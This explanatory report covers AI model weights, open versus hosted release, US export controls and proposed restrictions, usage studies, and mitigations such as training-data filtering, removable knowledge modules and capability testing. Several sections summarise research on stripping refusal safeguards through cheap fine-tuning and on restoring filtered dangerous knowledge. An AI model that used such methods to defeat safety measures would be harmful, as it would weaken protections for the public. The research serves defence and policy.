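# The Broad Usefulness of AI Model Weights and the Cost of Restricting Them

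## Model weights, open release and the ways states can restrict them

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Governments have begun to consider whether to stop some of this publication, since a model that can find security flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. The same model can also draft letters, translate, write code and sort customer complaints. Unlike the design of a nerve-gas shell, which has almost no civilian use, the weights of a general model have many civilian uses, so restricting them also withholds benefits. How much that loss should count in court, in economic terms and in politics is disputed.

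### Downloaded copies and hosted access

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever its user puts in. Engineers write the arrangement of those operations, the architecture, as ordinary code, but the program produces nonsense until it is trained. During training, the developer feeds the program large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, which determine how much the result of each operation counts, until the outputs become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, noted in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas the weights of an advanced model come only from running thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. But the finished weights are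 a file, and anyone who has it can copy it with basic equipment. A state that wants to control a model therefore tries to restrict the weights, which becomes very difficult once a single copy gets out.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its users don't need permission and can keep confidential data on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own examples, to make it better at one job. The bureau gave the example of translation, where it said small companies had built many of the best foreign-language applications on open-weight models, using expertise that the leading AI developers lacked. It also said that independent researchers use open weights to study how safe and trustworthy models are.

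Hardware limits who can run open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some run on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a laptop can load.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove this safeguard with further training. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) put the cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights also cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) discusses this problem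 alongside the gains in research and access that open weights bring.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers hosted access, which means that users send requests over the internet to a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can monitor what people ask, limit how much they ask, and cut them off. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, reported that it had closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the measures. A developer cannot monitor, limit or cut off people who already have the weights. Companies also host open-weight models and sell access to them, but each host can restrict only its own customers, who can switch to another host or run the model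 themselves.

### Export control

Much of the American debate uses the vocabulary of export control, which Cremean (2026) defines as the federal regulation of goods, services, technology and information that cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, many of which are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or other security-sensitive uses. A company needs an export licence, the government's permission for the transfer, to send a listed item to certain destinations. The bureau can also notify an individual company in writing that a particular product now requires a licence. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", under section 734.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). For example, an engineer in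 California who gives a controlled design to a visiting colleague from Shanghai has exported it to China under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *What is a deemed export?* that permanent residents and people with protected status do not count as foreign for this purpose. Research that scientists would ordinarily publish needs no licence.

US export rules exempt published software and technology, so, as the National Law Review noted, they do not cover weights that a developer has posted for everyone. The 2025 framework kept this exemption for open weights and placed no new restriction on hosted access. It required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, with a presumption of refusal for most of the world and easier terms for 18 partner destinations. The Commerce Department rescinded the framework in May 2025.

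It is less clear whether hosted access is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The Commerce Department departed from that view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Handing over the weights is a simpler case. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, concludes that access to weights probably is a release of technology, because weights and architecture together are the whole working model.

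### Five kinds of restriction

The bluntest measure is to ban developers from publishing weights, either altogether or above some level of capability. A ban stops new releases by developers whom the state can punish, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded or developers abroad. An August 2026 commentary in Just Security argued that for this reason an American ban would probably not slow China down. Most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a leading model, and they would turn to Chinese open models instead of American ones.

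An export licence is a milder restriction for closed weights, because the developer deals with a few known recipients and the government can examine each. But a file on a public website is available in every country at once, so a developer who needed a licence for foreign downloads would have to check every downloader's identity or not publish at all. Another Just Security commentary objects that such checks would make open models no longer open, and would do little about misuse at home because export controls don't cover domestic downloads. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

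Governments could also require a capability test before release. Evaluators would try to get the model to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the developer could publish only if the results fell below a set level. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes to make access to the American market depend on such tests for all models, open or closed. A writer in Tech Policy Press who calls a ban "a terrible idea" also sees no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Tests allow governments to treat models differently according to their capabilities. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 well below other leading models in cyber capability, according to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from another Chinese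 company, Zhipu, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Its level was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before. A limit on cyber capability might well have allowed the release of Kimi K3 and blocked that of Zhipu's model. However, a test cannot prevent users from modifying a model after it passes, or foreign developers from publishing without approval. The existing American scheme is even weaker because it is voluntary, and the White House framework behind it disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

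Other measures restrict the use of models rather than their publication. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Department of Defense and extend the ban to derivative models, meaning those made from a banned model by fine-tuning, compression or merging. A ban on business use would go much further. The government could impose one through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. According to Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), listing the Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

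The users most likely to obey a ban on use are those with legitimate purposes and a legal department, and the weights stay online for everyone else. Enforcement is hard even against ordinary firms. The House committees observed that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, likewise doubts that the government could enforce an outright ban on downloadable files.

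Limits on hosting apply to the cloud companies that run models for customers. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few hosts would take that risk, so their customers would lose access, while anyone with enough hardware could still run the models. For a model as large as Kimi K3, this would constrain small firms that rent their computing the most and a foreign intelligence service the least. Other rules restrict computing power instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, which do not cover the weights themselves.

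### The position in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026, Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cited a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The House committees concluded in November that it was no longer safe to assume even a six-month lead in that field.

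The arrival of Kimi K3 in mid-July led US officials to revive earlier plans for de facto bans, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Meta and others responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Zhou found that by mid-October the US government had neither listed the Chinese laboratories nor banned their models from the commercial market. Beijing could also cut off the supply. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

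### The central argument

The case against restricting weights often rests on their usefulness. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Model weights have very many legitimate uses.
2. A restriction on weights cannot spare those uses while it blocks the harmful ones.
3. The loss from a restriction is therefore large.
4. Large losses make a restriction hard to defend in court, costly, and politically short-lived.

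All four steps concern the drawbacks of restricting weights and don't measure the harm that a release might do, so someone could accept the whole argument and still favour restricting a sufficiently dangerous model. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned this way in 2025, when it left open weights unrestricted because the benefits "currently outweigh the risks" and said it would keep the risks under review.

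Few people dispute the first premise. Even the House committees, which want American businesses to use fewer Chinese models, found that companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting them because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The second premise is more disputed. The bureau argued in 2025 that hosted access could deliver the benefits of the most advanced models while the weights stayed protected. Hedlin hopes developers can remove dangerous capabilities before release and add safeguards that users cannot easily remove, but he presents these as methods for the United States to develop. The premise also fits a complete ban on release better than a capability test, which allows the release of every model that passes.

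The third premise does not follow from the first two alone. Users lose the difference between the value of the restricted model and that of the best remaining substitute. If a closed model did the same work at the same price, users would lose little from a ban on the open one, however many uses it had. The House committees found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that the market demands. This suggests that the loss would be substantial for now but would shrink if American developers caught up.

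The fourth premise combines three predictions, and the evidence for it is mixed. A new administration withdrew the 2025 framework after four months, saying it had "stifled American innovation". But the framework exempted open weights and also capped chip exports, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about restrictions on open models. The treatment of drones is evidence against the premise. In December 2025 the federal government restricted new foreign-made models, even though police departments, farmers, surveyors and power companies across the United States had come to rely on cheap aircraft from the Chinese maker DJI. Congress had earlier funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, years after small rural carriers had bought it because it was affordable and it worked.

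## What it means for a technology to have broad legitimate use

When people call a technology broadly useful, they can mean any of four things, which don't always go together:

- the number of distinct uses, such as translating, writing code or sorting complaints;
- the legitimate share, meaning the fraction of actual use that serves a legitimate purpose;
- the total value of all the legitimate use;
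- the number of people who depend on the thing and would be noticeably worse off without it.

In the argument about weights, breadth of use combines the number of uses with their total value. The share of use that is legitimate matters instead for judging how suspicious a seller or regulator should be of any one customer. The number of people who depend on the technology matters most in politics, since people tend to object when they lose something they need.

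The table gives rough ratings for five examples. Saxitoxin is a poison that some algae make and shellfish absorb, and laboratories keep small amounts to test seafood. Phosgene is a gas that armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics. A protein-design model proposes new proteins for a task, such as binding to a virus.

| | Distinct legitimate uses | Legitimate share | Total value | People who depend on it |
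|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | One main use | Nearly all | Very high | Many millions |
| Saxitoxin | Few | Nearly all | Modest | Few directly |
| Phosgene | Several, all industrial | Nearly all | High | Few firms directly, many consumers indirectly |
| Protein-design model | Few | Probably nearly all | Uncertain, possibly high | Some researchers |
| General language model | Very many | Probably nearly all | High | Unknown, but many people use one |

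The share of users who are legitimate hardly varies between technologies. It is as high for saxitoxin, a poison, as for insulin, yet an international treaty puts saxitoxin in the same class as nerve gas. So someone who defends open weights on the ground that almost all users are harmless is probably right about the users, but the same argument applies to saxitoxin. Counting uses can also mislead, because duct tape has more uses than insulin but is less important.

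Dependence is the hardest of the four to measure, because surveys count users. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, and a survey in which 58% of the British public had used a language model and 35% did so at least weekly. Someone who has tried a chatbot once does not depend on it, and even a daily user may be able to switch to another model in minutes. But user counts also leave out people who benefit indirectly, such as patients whose doctor uses a model to draft letters.

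### General-purpose technologies

Economists have a stricter idea of broad usefulness. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) defined a general-purpose technology by three properties: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes invention in those sectors more productive. They called the last property "innovational complementarity". The electric motor, for instance, replaced the steam engine in factories, but it also let engineers redesign the factories and invent household appliances.

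A technology can reach almost everyone without meeting this definition. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings Institution working paper, gives the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was being adopted. After that, output per hour stayed higher but did not keep growing faster.

Opinion on whether AI qualifies has shifted. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, described the early commercial applications as narrow but extremely profitable, and thought AI would need further innovations before it served many sectors. By September 2026, *AI and the Economy* (2026) stated with little argument that AI met all three conditions. The evidence for complementarity is perhaps clearest in software. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to experiment more with new libraries, which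 are packages of ready-made code used to build programs, and to combine libraries in new ways. This is invention by users of AI, as the definition requires, but the evidence comes from a single sector closely tied to AI.

AI as a whole therefore probably qualifies, but this does not settle much about whether a particular set of weights does. For example, a ban on one design of electric motor would not have deprived anyone of electricity. The definition also leaves out harm, and it makes the loss from a broad restriction hard to estimate, because part of that loss would be inventions that were never made.

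### How a treaty sorts chemicals by use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers substances ranging from nerve agents to ingredients of hand cream, and it restricts them according to their intended purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose, so a laboratory could not justify keeping a tank of sarin to test gas masks.

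Chlorine is the standard example of a dual-use chemical. Water companies disinfect with it, and it isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. But according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on the disarmament website The Trench, chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone deliberately releases it to harm or kill.

The lists, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what states should consider when they assign one. Danger counts in all three schedules, and so does the scale of legitimate use:

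- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes. It includes sarin, mustard gas and saxitoxin.
- Schedule 2 is for dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, from which a chemist can make either mustard gas or ink.
- Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene.

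OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) lists the civilian products made with each chemical or group of chemicals. Under "manufacture of", it lists "nothing" for the four groups of Schedule 1 ingredients. Triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, is an ingredient of a nitrogen mustard, but it is also used to make personal care, home maintenance and automotive products.

The burden on users falls as commercial use grows. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, but the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) requires advance notice only from sites that will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the year. The negotiators thus sorted chemicals by tonnage, as a stand-in for total value, rather than by legitimate share, which would have put almost every chemical in the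 loosest category.

Model weights fit part of this scheme. Governments can ban harmful purposes without restricting legitimate users, and most already do, since breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool is used. But the chemical treaty also relies on quantities. If an ink factory orders ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink requires, an inspector can ask where the rest went. With model weights, a translator and an attacker each download the same file once, so nothing about the download distinguishes them.

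### Claimed uses and real ones

Even nuclear explosives have had advocates for civilian use. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for them. Its planners proposed to blast out a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. In 1962 they tested the idea in the Nevada desert with a device called Sedan, which dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep and spread fallout across several states. Later they set off explosions underground to release natural gas, but the gas was radioactive and no utility sold it to customers. The programme ended in the 1970s after 27 tests, without digging a harbour or a canal. The idea did have a little practical value, since the Soviet Union put out several burning gas wells this way among its well over 100 peaceful explosions.

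Diplomats took these uses seriously enough to write them into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any nuclear explosive, including one meant for digging. In return, under Article V, they were to receive the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. The nuclear powers would have supplied the explosion as a service and kept the device, much as the provider of a closed model offers hosted access and keeps the weights. No country ever received such an explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban peaceful nuclear explosions too.

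A list of proposed uses is thus weak evidence of breadth. Plowshare's list was long, but because of the fallout, most of the projects on it were worse than conventional digging. Advocates of a new technology have an incentive to produce such lists, so a regulator would do better to ask which uses people have actually taken up and what they would do without the technology. The usage data below give a partial answer to the first question for language models.

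There is less evidence about the uses of narrow biological models. One such model is Evo 2, which was trained on DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released its weights in 2025. Biologists use it to predict which mutations cause disease and to propose new genetic sequences. In September 2025 researchers at the institute and Stanford University reported that they had used models from the same family to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Evo 2 cannot draft a letter or debug a website, so it has far fewer uses than a general language model, and far fewer people would notice its absence. Its total value could still be very large if one of those uses leads to a major drug.

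A restriction is easier to administer when a model has few users. A government could plausibly check the identity of every laboratory that needs a biological design model, but not of everyone who wants help with an email. This is a reason to treat narrow models with dangerous capabilities differently from general ones, even if the share of legitimate use is equally high for both.

### What people use models for

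The largest public study of usage, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. The study analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of requests and responses through a Google program that sorts text by topic, and gave the researchers the totals, so they could not read the requests themselves. The program processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each request, and only from customers who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount.

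Programming grew from roughly 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November, although consistent labels began only in May. In open-weight models, by contrast, about 52% of tokens went to role-play, which covers interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, and another 15 to 20% went to programming. The researchers think role-players prefer open models partly because they have fewer content filters. Across open and closed models together, about 15% of role-play tokens were labeled "adult". That label is not enough to determine whether the use is legitimate, which depends on the country and the content.

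These figures are biased toward programming. A programmer may submit an entire codebase with a question, and requests about code routinely exceed 20,000 tokens of input, so programming's share of tokens is much larger than its share of requests. The researchers also left the "others" category, for requests that fitted no main heading, out of most of their analyses. Its contents would be especially useful for counting distinct uses.

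*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The study used language models to classify the conversations and checked the results against human labels. Between 55 and 64% of conversations in each country were personal, and the rest were split about evenly between work and coursework. Programming made up only 7.6% of conversations even in India, where it was most common.

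Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used an algorithm to group conversations by similarity, without predefined topics. It produced between 36 and 53 topics per country. The largest in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%, while in India and Brazil it was health, at 8.0% and 9.2%. Current affairs came second in Nigeria. No topic reached a tenth of conversations in any of these countries. This is good evidence of many distinct uses, but weaker evidence of their value, because the researchers did not check whether the medical or academic answers were right.

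The participants were not typical of their countries, because all did small paid jobs online, two thirds were men, and many were students. They also used a closed model, so the results describe demand for a general assistant, not for open weights specifically.

OpenAI's own research found a similar pattern worldwide. According to the summary in *Brainrot* (2026), practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78% of ChatGPT use, and 70% of traffic was unrelated to work. Other studies may miss much of this variety because they sort conversations by job task, which leaves no obvious place for someone who wants to talk about a break-up. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all matched users' conversations to O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks people do in their jobs.

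None of these studies covers models that people run on their own machines, which only open weights allow. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that although small models' share of use on OpenRouter fell, their total use may have grown, because they are the models people most often run themselves. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about local use, drawing on about 52,000 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models locally, and a close reading of 134 of the discussions. Members wanted privacy, control, the freedom to experiment, and a model that a company could not change or withdraw. Some also wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship. The study explains why enthusiasts run models locally, but it does not measure how many people do so or how often.

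Some local use is valuable even though it involves few people and would hardly register in a count of tokens or users. Researchers who follow the health of thousands of people over decades must clean and combine the records before analysing them, and privacy rules may forbid sending the data to an outside company. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) found that open-weight models running entirely on local computers could reproduce much of the code that human specialists had written for this job, though a person should still review the result.

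Another possible measure is the number of published models and projects. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024. That is a lot of activity, but many of the models are compressed or lightly modified copies of others, and a project may have no users apart from its author. Özcan and colleagues also say that studies of the economic effect of open weights are scarce.

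### Why a tiny harmful share can still do great harm

The topic labels in these studies don't separate legitimate from harmful use. A request to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) counts as programming whether it comes from a criminal or from someone testing their own system. It is very plausible that nearly all use of AI models is legitimate, but this claim rests mostly on common sense about who the users are.

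Even if almost all use of a technology is legitimate, the total harm is still the number of uses, multiplied by the share that is harmful, multiplied by the average harm of each harmful use. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to figures that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite. If one in 100,000 of them wanted to do serious harm, that would be 7,000 people, even though 99.999% of users would have no such intent.

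The share of a model's users who are attackers can also fall without the model becoming any safer. If a model has a million users, 1,000 of them attackers, and 99 million harmless people start to use it, the attackers' share falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, but there are as many attackers as before and they can do as much damage. The new users do add to the benefits, which may well be a good reason to keep the model available.

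A study of ordinary size also could not detect a harmful share this small. By a standard statistical rule, if a random sample of *n* people contains no case of something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If someone had searched the histories of all 1,252 people in the four-country study and found no harmful user, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 417, or about 1.7 million of 700 million users. This calculation also assumes a random sample, but people who use ChatGPT to commit fraud are unlikely to sell their histories to a university.

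The average harm is just as uncertain, since one successful attack can do more damage than thousands of petty scams. The world produces tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, nearly all of it for legitimate purposes. According to the OPCW's investigators, a Syrian government helicopter dropped two cylinders of it, a negligible share of world production, on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

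Some of the people who would misuse a model will fail, and others could have done the same damage with a search engine or an older model. A fair estimate therefore includes only the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. The share of use that is legitimate doesn't help estimate marginal risk either, because that risk depends on what attackers can do without the model.

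## Whether harmful uses can be restricted without losing the useful ones

The argument against restricting weights assumes that a restriction cannot block harmful uses without also blocking legitimate ones. Whether this is true depends on how separable the two kinds of use are. They are highly separable for colour photocopiers, many of which stop copying when they detect a pattern that central banks print on banknotes, which hinders counterfeiters without affecting other users. They are hard to separate for kitchen knives, because any blade that can cut meat can also injure a person.

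Broad use makes a restriction costly only where separability is low, meaning that the harmful uses are hard to block without also blocking useful ones. If a model's legitimate uses are worth *V* a year and a restriction blocks a fraction *q* of that value, users lose at most *q* × *V* a year, and less if they have a good substitute. Broad use raises *V*, but high separability lowers *q*. Suppose a general model is worth $10 billion a year to its users, and its developer blocks its use in one dangerous field that accounts for 1% of this value. The users lose at most $100 million a year. A complete ban on a specialised tool worth $500 million a year could cost its users five times as much, even though the tool has far fewer uses.

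When a model's weights are open, a block on harmful uses also has to keep working after users modify the model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't meet this requirement. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss almost to zero by rewarding answers to unsafe requests, and the model kept its general abilities. The alternatives are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the published weights or to restrict only the models that turn out to be dangerous.

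### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model has never trained on a subject, an attacker has much less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using published biology papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents with little computation. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classifies the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

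The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on everything. For another, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, 8 to 9% of the total. For a third, they used the second stage during the last part of training, where the small model classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

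Filtering removed most of the target knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer to a question separately, so that the models could not compare the options. The researchers found no loss on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the older safeguards.

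This is good evidence that filtering outlasts refusal training, but a determined group could still get around it. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They think the harder part would be collecting good data, since the set of papers and test questions they used cost its makers over $200,000. With open weights, however, only one group has to pay this, because it could publish the retrained model for everyone else to download.

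An attacker can also give the model the missing information along with the question. The filtered models did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences they tried withstood this method when it was combined with fine-tuning. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could have read it without the model, so the model may not add much. The same workaround helps legitimate users, since a virologist can paste in a paper that the model was not trained on.

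Virologists still lose the most. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests for lost knowledge because they overlapped too much with the biothreat questions, so the finding of no loss applies to most users but not to the specialists closest to the removed material. The models were also small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open models of their size, so the side effects on a leading model might differ.

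Removing only part of the relevant training data may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full data. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Filtering* why a filter might have to be very thorough. Labelling harmful text is expensive at scale, and larger models learn more from each example, so even a few documents that slip through could be enough to teach a dangerous skill.

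### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable module

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted a second version for vetted virologists would have to train it separately, which is too expensive for a leading model. Researchers at AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a way to get both versions from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

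Before training, the developer adds a few extra neurons, the network's basic computing units, to every layer of the model. Each dual-use subject gets its own group of them, called a module. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but the training algorithm mostly adjusts the module and often freezes the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

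Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed the ability nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The removal also withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM removed more of the dangerous ability than filtering, which matters because labels are expensive.

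Publishing the weights with the dangerous module still attached would give it to everyone, so the developer would have to delete the module first and offer the complete model only through hosted access, to people it had checked. Compared with filtering, ordinary users would lose about as little, and vetted specialists would lose less. Specialists who need to run the complete model on their own machines would still be unable to do so. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic mentions this work as a promising way to make open models safer.

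The evidence is still thin. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could help someone do something. Deleting a module set larger models further back relative to complete models of the same size, but they were still better at the deleted subject than the smaller ones, and this absolute level of ability matters more for safety.

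### Restricting only the models that fail a test

A rule based on a capability test permits or restricts each model as a whole, without changing its weights. Users lose nothing if a model passes, but if it fails they lose all its uses, including letters and translations, except those the best permitted model can handle. Users lose little under such a rule as long as the most useful models are not also the most dangerous.

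The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that its general abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to those of one from February 2026. In this model, at least, the two kinds of ability were about equally advanced. If they keep rising together, a fixed limit on cyber ability will eventually block the best general models too, and users will lose more each year.

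A useful test must also cover the model an attacker could make from the published weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The ordinary version scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat human experts, so testers who looked only at the ordinary version would have badly misjudged the risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model still fell below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and OpenAI released the weights. But a passing result can become outdated, because attackers may later have better methods than the testers did.

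Testing before release is practical even for a foreign open model, if the developer offers hosted access first. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed, so the low score reflects limited ability rather than refusals.

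The voluntary American testing framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" ability that brings a model under it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

Some critics think testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. Testing the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did, answers the objection better. MacCarthy also argues that banning models that fail would have some effect, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and both are subject to American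 law. MacCarthy accepts that reaching attackers abroad would take international cooperation.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Some dangerous biological knowledge has few ordinary uses. Hardly anyone needs a model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious, so a developer can remove this knowledge without affecting people who want help with a spreadsheet. But harmful and useful knowledge still overlap. One question in the biothreat test used by O'Brien and colleagues is about which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which gene therapists need to know.

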